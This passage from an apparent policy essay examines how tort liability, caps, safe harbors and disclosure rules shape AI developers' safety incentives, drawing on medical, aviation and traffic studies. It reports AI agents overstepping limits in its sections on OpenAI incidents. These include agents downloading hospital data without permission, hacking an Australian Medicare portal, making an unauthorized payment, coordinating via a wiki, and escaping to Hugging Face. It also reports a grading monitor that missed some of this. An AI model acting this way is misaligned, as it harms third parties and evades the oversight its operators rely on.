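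Developers have also been discussing limits on speed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but noted that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within such a limit and still race to improve its models through reinforcement learning.

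Gan expects voluntary pledges on speed to fail because each company would gain by breaking them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. It might still strengthen liability, since a plaintiff could point to an audit that a developer skipped. An agreement on pace could also raise antitrust problems, which gives liability a practical advantage.

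Some competitors are beyond the reach of US courts. Tan's liability rule requires an authority that both players obey, and the United States and China have no such authority over them. Even ordinary damages are hard to collect from a foreign developer that keeps its assets outside the United States. Supporters of a cap can reasonably argue that uncapped liability slows American companies but not these competitors.

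The strength of that argument depends on whether the leader's closest competitor is American or foreign. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety depends on its gap to that competitor. If both companies are American, they face the same courts, and one gains most of the lead that the other loses. In the example with nine dollars of lost lead for each dollar of precautions, the cap saves the developer $41 million in precautions and about $370 million in lead, and adds about $640 million to the expected harm to other people. If the lead would otherwise pass to a foreign company, the $370 million is a loss to the country and may be an underestimate. Congress could instead require foreign developers to post a bond before selling in the United States, as Texas did with drillers, although that would not reach a company that simply published its model's weights abroad.

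### What developers have written about competitors

Developers' safety policies show that they take competitors into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

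Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has come to depend more on what competitors do. The first version, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training models whose safety it could not assure in advance. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This willingness to wait only when ahead largely matches the behavior the 2016 model predicts.

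Competitors' carelessness also reduces a developer's exposure to liability for misuse. Causation is harder to prove when criminals could have got the same help from another model, and courts may expect less of a developer when others take fewer precautions.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the document as saying that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. Companies list even unlikely problems in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings alone are weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions.

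Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. This is consistent with a company that wants a rule for everyone but is unwilling to slow down before its competitors do, though a company that simply wanted to win would behave the same way.

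EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights. So competition had not eliminated costly precautions, at least for security. But a thief could have passed the weights to a competitor, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to protect them. Competition leaves developers the least reason to delay for precautions that mostly protect people outside the company, such as checking whether a model could help someone start a pandemic.

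## When liability produces secrecy or paperwork instead of care

Testing whether a model could help someone start a pandemic creates a record. If the result is worrying and the developer releases the model anyway, a plaintiff can later use that record in court. A developer can reduce its exposure to liability by making the model safer, but also by skipping the test, not writing down the result or getting a customer to accept the risk, none of which protects the public.

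### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability discourages developers from investigating their models and from disclosing what they find. A record of thorough testing can help a developer show that it took care. But it may also help a plaintiff prove causation, or prove that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident. If the developer never looks for the flaw, victims have a 10 percent chance of holding it liable for an accident, so its expected damages are $50 million. If it looks, it finds the flaw and halves the risk with a partial fix. But victims can now use its files to prove that it knew, which raises their chance of holding it liable to 60 percent and its expected damages to $150 million. In this invented example, looking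 for the flaw halves the risk of an accident but triples the developer's expected damages. Looking would reduce those damages only if the fix removed more than five sixths of the risk.

A liability cap makes investigating less costly. With a $10 billion cap, the developer's expected damages are $5 million if it doesn't investigate and $15 million if it does, so investigating adds $10 million, compared with $100 million without the cap. If an accident would also cost the developer $50 billion in company value, investigating saves it a net $25 million without the cap and $115 million with it. A cap could therefore encourage investigation by a developer with other strong reasons for care. This argument holds only if knowledge greatly increases the chance of being held liable. If knowledge merely doubled that chance, the cap would not change the decision.

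Makers of toxic chemicals have the same reason to avoid testing, but Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI. Regulators can require chemical companies and carmakers to test their products and report hazards, while AI developers face far fewer such rules. Outsiders can't easily make up for missing tests. If a carmaker ignores a brake fault, crash statistics may eventually reveal it, but nobody has statistics on models that evade human control. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, and independent testers have a reason not to offend the companies because they depend on them for access to the models.

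Strict liability would only partly solve this. Plaintiffs would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that a model can cause harm would also become more dangerous to the developer, because plaintiffs would mainly need to prove causation.

Ramakrishnan adds that if a developer learns it has caused ruinous harm, it might take even bigger risks before a court rules, hoping to earn enough to survive. Staying silent about the harm would give it more time to try.

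### What lawyers do after a data breach

The most detailed evidence that companies manage records to avoid liability comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers got in. The researchers sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

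American plaintiffs can usually demand a company's relevant documents. However, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, including communications with experts the lawyer hires to help give legal advice. A related rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Hacked companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the investigators. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020.

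None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged breach investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Another spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers also avoided written recommendations, because if investigators suggest nine improvements and the client makes only three, a plaintiff can blame the next breach on the other six.

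Several lawyers said they were least likely to request a report when the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so the companies with the most to learn may have received the least in writing. Lawyers also restricted conversations between investigators and the client's staff and often refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing.

The interviews also contain some evidence that lawyers order fewer written reports when plaintiffs can obtain them more easily. In 2020 a court ruled that Capital One could not use privilege to withhold a report on its data breach. One lawyer estimated that about 75 percent of cases had produced written reports before the ruling, and that at least 75 percent produced none afterward. Other lawyers described a similar change.

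Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. They also didn't compare the later security of companies that received reports with that of companies that didn't, so the claim that secrecy weakens security depends on practitioners' judgment. Lawyers may exaggerate the need for confidentiality because it keeps them in charge of a profitable business. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, adds data on commercial relationships and a workshop to validate the findings. But it also relies on 69 expert interviews and shares three authors with the first study, so it is not independent confirmation.

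Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that plaintiffs' investigations helped start car recalls, and notes that several families suing OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. But plaintiffs can obtain only documents that exist, and the breach lawyers had learned to keep documents from being created.

### Procedures and contracts

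Secrecy also made it harder for cyber insurers to reduce risk. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain that most companies did not report incidents such as ransomware attacks, partly because they feared lawsuits. Even insurers' own claims files often omitted which safeguards a hacked client had used, because the lawyers the insurers supplied sometimes didn't want this on record. Insurers required common measures such as firewalls without good evidence of which ones worked best. They also failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

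Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that liability and insurance did little to reduce cyber losses. They expect greater liability for AI to produce "symbolic safeguards" that reduce legal exposure more than danger. Their evidence that insurers failed is good, but their evidence about the effect of liability is weaker, because nobody knows how large the losses would have been without lawsuits. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so losses could rise even while companies became more careful. A hacked company also suffers much of the damage itself, which gives it a reason to improve security that an AI developer lacks when its model harms strangers.

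Some doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, a practice called defensive medicine. An AI developer might similarly write longer warnings or add a committee that approves every release. Negligence law can encourage such procedures because courts compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors. Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in this, because a company's top lawyer can tell executives that following best practices for testing offers some protection in court. Lawyers could not make that argument under strict liability.

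How much this improves safety depends on how well the practices work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. A second model was grading the agent's work, but it did not consistently flag the behavior and marked some of the responses correct. A jury might well have counted automated grading as a precaution, even though it missed much of the problem. Nothing suggests, however, that OpenAI added the grader to impress a court.

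Developers can also use contracts to shift risk to customers. Software companies' terms of service commonly limit what a customer can recover, and some make business customers pay for claims arising from their use of the product. This can improve safety when the customer is better able to prevent the harm. A hospital, for example, can require a doctor to check a chatbot's advice. Shifting risk doesn't help when the flaw is in the model and the customer can't detect it.

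Contracts don't bind people who didn't sign them, so they offer a developer little protection from claims by the victims of a catastrophe, although the developer may be able to recover some of the damages from a customer. Large customers can also shift risk back to the developer through indemnities, like the uncapped ones that Anthropic disclosed.

### Giving developers a reason to look

Courts can treat ignorance as negligence. The Pennsylvania drug ruling mentioned earlier applies to companies that knew or should have known a drug was too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that skipped an obvious test could lose on the same reasoning. The table adds this rule and a safe harbor (legal protection for companies that meet set conditions) to the example of the hidden flaw.

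| Rule | Expected damages if the developer doesn't look | Expected damages if it looks and halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 million | $150 million |
| $10 billion cap | $5 million | $15 million |
| Courts often treat not looking as negligence, which raises the chance of liability from 10 to 40 percent | $200 million | $150 million |
| A safe harbor for developers that look and disclose lowers their chance of liability from 60 to 10 percent | $50 million | $25 million |

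Holding a developer negligent for not knowing about a danger works best when other developers already test for it. A jury is less likely to blame a company for failing to look for a danger that nobody had described, but society most needs developers' help with those dangers.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, total damages would have to more than triple before investigating became cheaper than not investigating, and a $10 billion cap that included the extra damages would keep them from rising that far. Ramakrishnan also suggests making executives and directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company hadn't regularly employed independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough, and wants regulation that requires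 developers to investigate and gives outsiders the power to check.

A safe harbor makes disclosure safer for the company but weakens its incentive to take further precautions. In the example, the protected developer has $10 billion at stake instead of $60 billion, so each further precaution is worth a sixth as much to it. The public must then rely on whoever sets the safe harbor's conditions to require those precautions.

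Under Ball's proposal, the private bodies that certify developers would set the standards. Protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse could encourage them to test for misuse, since a record of known risks would do less damage in court. This protection would give developers no new reason to admit that their own agents had broken into someone's computer, because they would still be liable for that.

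Schwarcz and colleagues propose a narrower exchange for data breaches. An investigator's documents would stay confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired the investigator, but the company would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis. This seems better suited to poorly understood AI risks than broad immunity, because it protects candid investigation without reducing what victims can recover. Its success would depend largely on whether the required disclosures gave victims enough to prove their case.

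Mandatory reporting can also reduce secrecy, but weak penalties limit its effect. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, even for disasters that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. A developer that expected disclosure to add $100 million to the damages it owed would save money by withholding the information and paying the fine. A duty to report only known incidents also gives a company no reason to look for others.

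*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It considers how to combine mandatory and voluntary reports, whether to include near misses, and whether a regulator should run the system. Companies might be more candid about near misses with an agency that can't punish them, but that agency couldn't make them fix anything.

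### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In early September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki to coordinate while doing ordinary web searches. OpenAI had known for weeks but kept quiet during the fallout from the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). A European code that OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that developers should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such behavior.

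OpenAI then disclosed much more. On September 16 it published six incident reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for tracking and disclosing such behavior. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June. It had also warned more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) linked to growing legal risk.

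This is good evidence against the claim that liability always makes developers hide problems. Some of those organizations might never have noticed the activity, and OpenAI gave them information they could use to sue. It also searched for incidents, and three of the four cases it added in October had been unknown to the company until August or September. Forlini reports that OpenAI responded to the incidents by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation and monitoring more of their activity.

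But the disclosures came after the Hugging Face breach and the wiki revelations had made it harder to stay silent. They are weak evidence of what a developer does when nobody outside is asking questions, and outsiders can't tell how many incidents remain unpublished. A company might also disclose an agent's unauthorized cryptocurrency payment, one of the October cases, but hide evidence that could make it liable for billions of dollars.

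The Australian Medicare breach is the better evidence of secrecy. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an Australian government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, saying it had found no evidence of access to patient records and offering a briefing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

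OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days between the hack and the email. That part of the delay suggests poor monitoring more than concealment, although a company that fears what it will find has less reason to monitor closely. OpenAI knew for at least the last 29 days without telling the Australian government. Its lawyers may have held up the warning, but checking the finding and preparing notices to other organizations could also have taken weeks. The released documents record what Australian officials wrote and received, so they can't show whether anyone at OpenAI delayed the email for fear of a lawsuit.

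## What happened in medicine, products and transport when liability changed

Economists who study liability compare similar people or places that happened to face different legal rules. This is the closest they can get to rerunning an event without the threat of lawsuits, which would show, for example, whether OpenAI would have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach sooner.

Differences in liability often arise when a law changes in some states and not in others. Suppose a state caps damages, and preventable injuries in its hospitals then rise from 50 to 58 per 10,000 patients, while in states that left the law alone they rise from 50 to 52. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the second increase from the first, which gives an estimated effect of 6 more injuries per 10,000 patients. The estimate is valid only if, without the cap, injuries would have risen by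 the same amount in that state as in the others. If the legislature capped damages because the state's hospitals were already in trouble, the estimate wrongly counts the effects of that trouble as effects of the cap.

Researchers can avoid that problem when the law bars some people from suing and the reason has nothing to do with how careful anyone is. American service members are the best example. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* blocked suits over injuries resulting from military service. Congress created a process for malpractice claims in 2019, but few have succeeded.

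### Patients who could not sue

Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this rule in *Defensive Medicine* to study the extra care that doctors provide to protect themselves from lawsuits. Because this care may not benefit patients, evidence that doctors change their behavior when they fear a lawsuit does not show that liability makes medicine safer.

Service members cannot sue over care in military hospitals, but they can sue if a civilian hospital under contract to the military treats them. The Military Health System also treats their families, who can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber used family members to measure how care differs between the two kinds of hospital for reasons other than immunity. In a version of the calculation that covers all ages, family members received about 5 percent less care in military hospitals than in civilian ones, while service members received about 9 percent less.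 Immunity from lawsuits would account for the difference of about 4 percentage points.

The military also closed some of its hospitals during the study period. According to Frakes and Gruber's online appendix, a closure made people living nearby 23 percent less likely to receive inpatient care at a military hospital. The closures therefore moved some service members, for reasons unrelated to their health, to hospitals where they could sue.

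*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that both methods produced the same result. Patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care and 22 percent less diagnostic testing. The 5 percent figure is rough. In the appendix, estimates for conditions that could not wait ranged from about 2 to 4 percent, and some estimates for all ages reached 13 percent.

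Frakes and Gruber found no sign that immunity from liability harmed patients, though they did not consider the results conclusive. They examined deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents across about 2.45 million hospital stays between 2003 and 2013. The patients were unusually healthy. Fewer than 1 in 200 died within 90 days, and about 1.5 percent of stays involved a safety incident, so careless treatment was less likely to cause serious harm than in an ordinary hospital. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, which gives them less financial reason to order extra procedures.

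### Births when states changed the law

When doctors do earn more from extra procedures, reducing liability can have the opposite effect. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) studied a 10 percent sample of births from 1989 to 2001 in American states that changed their tort laws during that period. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the rate of cesarean sections by about 5 percent and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by about 6 percent.

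Currie and MacLeod explain the increase by noting that doctors earned roughly twice as much for a cesarean as for a normal delivery. If profit and convenience lead doctors to perform unnecessary cesareans, fear of a lawsuit discourages them, and a cap on damages weakens that fear. A cap could have the same effect on an AI developer with a commercial reason to release a model early.

Another reform had the opposite effect. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect all the damages from any defendant who shares the blame, usually the one with the most money. Many states changed this rule so that only a defendant at least half responsible could owe the full amount. After the change, cesareans fell by about 7 percent and preventable complications by 13 percent. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors took more care because their liability depended more on their own conduct and less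 on a nurse's or a hospital's. Dividing damages among several AI companies may likewise strengthen the incentive of the company most responsible for the harm, which complicates the earlier point that it weakens each company's incentive.

Two further results suggest that the laws themselves caused these changes. First, neither reform affected complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births. Second, cesarean rates fell in the 12 months before a court struck down a cap. Patients injured while a cap was in force can usually claim full damages once it is struck down, so doctors who expected such a ruling had reason to be careful before it came. New caps, which don't apply to earlier injuries, had no effect in advance.

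The effect of caps on complications is the weakest of these findings. It became less certain when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Most states with caps had adopted them in the mid-1980s, before the data begin, so the study relies on a fairly small set of changes that may be unusual. Neither reform measurably affected newborns' health in their study. *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) found no association between bad birth outcomes and either tort reforms or the price of malpractice insurance.

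The size of the cap also seems to matter. The average cap in the data was about $474,000. Currie and MacLeod estimated that a cap of $1.6 million or more would have almost no effect on cesareans, though the result was only marginally significant. The estimate fits the theory that a cap changes nothing if it exceeds the losses people expect.

### Hospital injuries after damage caps

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after such caps. According to a Jotwell review of an earlier version of the paper, the increase was 10 to 15 percent compared with 26 states that did not adopt caps during the period. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not measurably rise.

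It is surprising that doctors responded at all. According to the review, only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims receives no payment, so q, the chance of being held liable, is below 2 percent. Insurance usually pays the damages, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on that doctor's own record. In the earlier calculations, a developer with such a low q and no other reason to take care spent nothing on precautions.

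But doctors have other reasons to fear a lawsuit. Currie and MacLeod note that a case takes time and causes distress, and that a federal database, which hospitals can search, records every malpractice payment made for a doctor. They cite evidence that caps reduce the number of lawsuits as well as the size of awards, presumably because lawyers turn down cases that would pay too little. A medical cap can therefore spare doctors from being sued at all. A $10 billion cap on AI liability would still leave victims plenty of reason to sue, so evidence from medical caps may exaggerate how much an AI cap would change behavior.

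The hospital study identifies injuries from billing records, which miss many of them. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that some other change in health care or regulation might have made hospitals in the five states less safe. Earlier studies mostly found smaller effects or none. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* used hospital data from 1979 to 2005 and concluded that liability improves care modestly at most.

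### Why immunity looked harmless and caps did not

Neither the military study nor the hospital study found an increase in deaths when liability fell. Their findings differ on less serious injuries, probably because liability fell in different ways. A military doctor can order fewer scans for a soldier who cannot sue. But the same hospital also treats soldiers' families, who can sue, and would struggle to run one infection-control program for soldiers and another for everyone else. The military study therefore mainly measures choices that doctors make patient by patient, and many of the tests they skipped may have been of little use.

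A damage cap lowers a hospital's liability exposure for all its patients, so managers have less reason to pay for staffing, training and equipment that protect everybody. Lower spending on these would take years to show up in injury rates, which fits the gradual increase that Zabinski and Black found. They did not observe hospitals' spending on safety, so this explanation is a guess.

The difference in patients may matter too, because a young soldier is more likely to recover from a mistake than an elderly patient with several illnesses. Or the hospital study may be wrong, if something other than the caps caused the injuries.

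A cap on AI developers' liability would resemble the hospital caps more than military immunity, because it would reduce exposure for the whole organization. The hospital evidence is therefore more relevant, but it is less certain. Medicine offers good evidence that liability changes how much care doctors provide, but weaker evidence that it prevents injuries.

### Old airplanes and their owners

The owner of a small airplane can do much more to prevent a crash than a patient can do to prevent a surgeon's mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, lawsuits against the makers of small airplanes multiplied, often over planes that were decades old. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and attribute a 90 percent fall in new aircraft sales to these expenses. Pilots kept flying old planes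 or built their own, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000.

Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which exempted manufacturers from product liability claims once a small aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this age limit to study moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the cost. It examined how owners reacted when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

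The end of manufacturers' liability for planes they had sold long before was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident. Tabarrok explains in a blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), that the law made a clean test because manufacturers could not change these planes, so any improvement had to come from pilots and owners. Modest decreases in flying seem to account for part of the fall.

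Because of the same feature, the study measures how owners responded but not whether the law made manufacturers design new aircraft less carefully. It also offers little support for capping liability for third-party harm, since a pilot who loses the right to sue can check the engine or stay on the ground in bad weather, while a stranger injured by an AI system usually has no comparable precaution to take.

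The result is more relevant to harm that customers can prevent. If a business can't recover its losses from a developer, it may supervise an AI agent more closely. A developer that has published a model's weights is in a similar position to the maker of a 20-year-old airplane. Liability can still influence its next release but can't improve the copies other people already have.

### Liability and new products

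Nelson and Drews's findings suggest that heavy liability can leave people using older and more dangerous products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers more broadly. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, liability raised research and development spending, relative to the size of the business, by 15 percent, for example from $100 million to $115 million. When liability costs were very high, liability reduced this spending.

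The increase came more from research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if plaintiffs mostly sue over a product's design. But research spending is an indirect measure of safety. Some of it may have gone into features unrelated to accidents, and companies that develop many new products may also attract more lawsuits.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened when US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell sharply relative to a comparison group, although the implant makers' own liability had not changed. The study found no significant effect on polymer patenting.

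The likely reason is that suppliers could avoid liability more easily by no longer selling to implant makers than by improving their materials. Suppose a chemical company earns $100,000 a year from selling a polymer to implant makers and expects those sales to bring $1 million a year in legal costs. It will stop selling to them and keep its other customers, which reduces its activity level without making its materials safer.

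AI developers could respond in the same way by refusing to serve hospitals or schools. This supports Ball's concern that liability for customers' conduct could hold back useful products. A catastrophe cap would not necessarily help, because ordinary claims would be enough to drive a developer out of a small market.

Galasso and Luo measured innovation rather than patients' health. Some of the missing implants would have saved lives, and others might have been defective. In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied lawsuits against device makers themselves and found a narrower response. Both the companies sued and other companies selling the same type of device became less likely to introduce new products. Other types of device were unaffected, and the companies did not slow their patenting. A lawsuit against one chatbot company might likewise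 make its competitors more cautious about similar chatbots, without changing their research on more capable models.

### Drivers who could not be sued

Under no-fault motor insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurer, and the law limits their right to sue whoever caused the crash. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many of them adopted no-fault laws or made insurance compulsory. It estimates that the reduction in liability under no-fault increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent.

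Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes apart from liability, since they may die in one. If they still became less careful when their liability fell, then liability can matter even to people with another strong motive for care, which counts against the argument that AI developers' concern for their reputation or mission makes a liability cap harmless. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the study, suggests that people may respond by driving a little faster, wearing seat belts less often, or simply driving more.

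The size of no-fault insurance's effect on traffic deaths is uncertain. It is about 10 percent in the NBER summary's headline but 6 percent in the study's own abstract. According to the Jotwell review, there have been nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question. Some researchers found marked increases in deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted pure no-fault systems, while others found no effect in American states. States that chose no-fault may also have differed from the others in ways that affected road safety.

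Cohen and Dehejia also found that deaths rose as more drivers bought insurance. *On the Road Again* similarly reports that states requiring more coverage had higher death rates between 1982 and 2006. Compulsory insurance makes drivers better able to compensate their victims, but it also spares them from paying out of their own pockets. In contrast, environmental results improved under the Texas bonding rule for oil and gas producers. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary car insurers can see little of how someone drives.

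### Tort reform and accidental deaths

The studies of hospitals and roads suggest that less liability leads to more harm. The most prominent evidence to the contrary is *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007), which compared accidental deaths across states, excluding road deaths. It associates the tort reforms that states adopted between 1981 and 2000 with 24,000 fewer deaths, or about 1,200 a year. Caps on pain-and-suffering damages and product liability reforms were each associated with fewer deaths.

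Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people bought more of them. People may also have taken more care when they expected less compensation, as the airplane owners did. If so, a cap could save lives even though it makes companies less careful. For example, an AI system that catches doctors' mistakes might prevent more deaths than it causes.

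But the pattern is hard to explain. A companion study, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006), associated the reforms with about 7,500 more deaths on the roads. Some individual reforms also had opposite associations in the two studies. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths off the roads but more on them, while deducting insurance payouts from a victim's damages was associated with more deaths off the roads but fewer on them. Different kinds of accident might respond in opposite ways, but statistical noise could also produce this pattern, particularly because states often passed several reforms together.

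Accidental deaths are also an imprecise measure, because many, such as those from falls at home, would never lead to a lawsuit. Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005) called an early version of the research "junk science". Public Citizen is an advocacy group that opposes limits on lawsuits, but the inconsistencies are reason enough not to rely on the figure of 24,000.

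### When liability changes conduct

The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Change in liability | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Gruber | Service members cannot sue military hospitals | 2.45 million hospital stays, 2003–2013 | 5% less inpatient care; no measurable harm | Unusually healthy patients; more doctors on salary |
| Currie and MacLeod | States adopted or lost tort reforms | 10% of births in states that changed their laws, 1989–2001 | Caps: 5% more cesareans and 6% more preventable complications | The result for complications depends partly on a few large states |
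| Zabinski and Black | Five states capped pain-and-suffering damages | Hospitals in those states and 26 others | 10–15% more preventable injuries in an early version; no measurable rise in deaths | Something else may have changed in the five states |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Makers became exempt when aircraft reached 18 years | Small US aircraft | 13.6% lower probability of an accident | Measures owners' care, not manufacturers' |
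| Viscusi and Moore | Liability costs differed | US manufacturers | 15% more research spending at average costs; a fall at very high costs | Research spending is not a measure of safety |
| Galasso and Luo | Polymer suppliers' risk of lawsuits rose | US polymer suppliers and medical implants | Large fall in implant innovation | Does not show whether patients were better or worse off |
| Cohen and Dehejia | States adopted no-fault insurance | 50 states and the District of Columbia, 1970–1998 | About 6% more traffic deaths | Other American studies found no effect |
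| Rubin and Shepherd | States adopted various tort reforms | US states, 1981–2000 | 24,000 fewer accidental deaths off the roads | Some reforms had the opposite association with road deaths |

These results and the evidence on polluting factories and oil wells suggest that liability is most likely to change conduct when harm is frequent, its cause can be traced, the defendant can pay, and the defendant controls the precautions that would prevent it. No single study tested all four conditions. They describe the settings where researchers found responses, which are also the easiest settings to study.

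That problem is greatest for frequency. Births, car crashes and hospital injuries happen often enough for doctors, companies and insurers to learn what leads to a lawsuit, and for economists to detect a change of 5 percent. A disaster that might happen once in a century gives both groups few cases to study, so the lack of evidence that companies respond to liability for such disasters is not evidence that they don't. Everyday AI harms, such as false statements by chatbots and minor intrusions by agents, are already common enough to meet the frequency condition. AI catastrophes are too rare, though developers could learn something from near misses if courts made them expensive.

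Malpractice law influenced doctors even though very few injured patients sued, because those who did knew which hospital to blame. Victims of everyday AI harm can often identify the model responsible, and victims of a developer's own escaped agent could too, but investigators might never trace a pandemic to a chatbot.

The largest developers can pay for everyday harm and for some catastrophes, though not the worst. But judging by the insurance results, a developer might take less care if its insurer paid the full amount without checking its precautions, as a well-insured driver might.

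Developers who have not published a model's weights control many of the precautions against everyday harm, such as retraining the model, monitoring conversations and blocking dangerous users. For catastrophes, developers control testing, containment and the decision to release, but nobody yet knows a precaution that works against some dangers. In those cases, liability could reduce the risk only by deterring a developer from training or releasing the model, much as the polymer suppliers' liability reduced the number of new implants.

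An agent escape that caused tens of billions of dollars of damage would come closer to meeting all four conditions than most other catastrophes would. Such an escape would still be rare, but smaller escapes like the one that reached Hugging Face give developers some experience of what can go wrong.

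## The oil spill liability cap and offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

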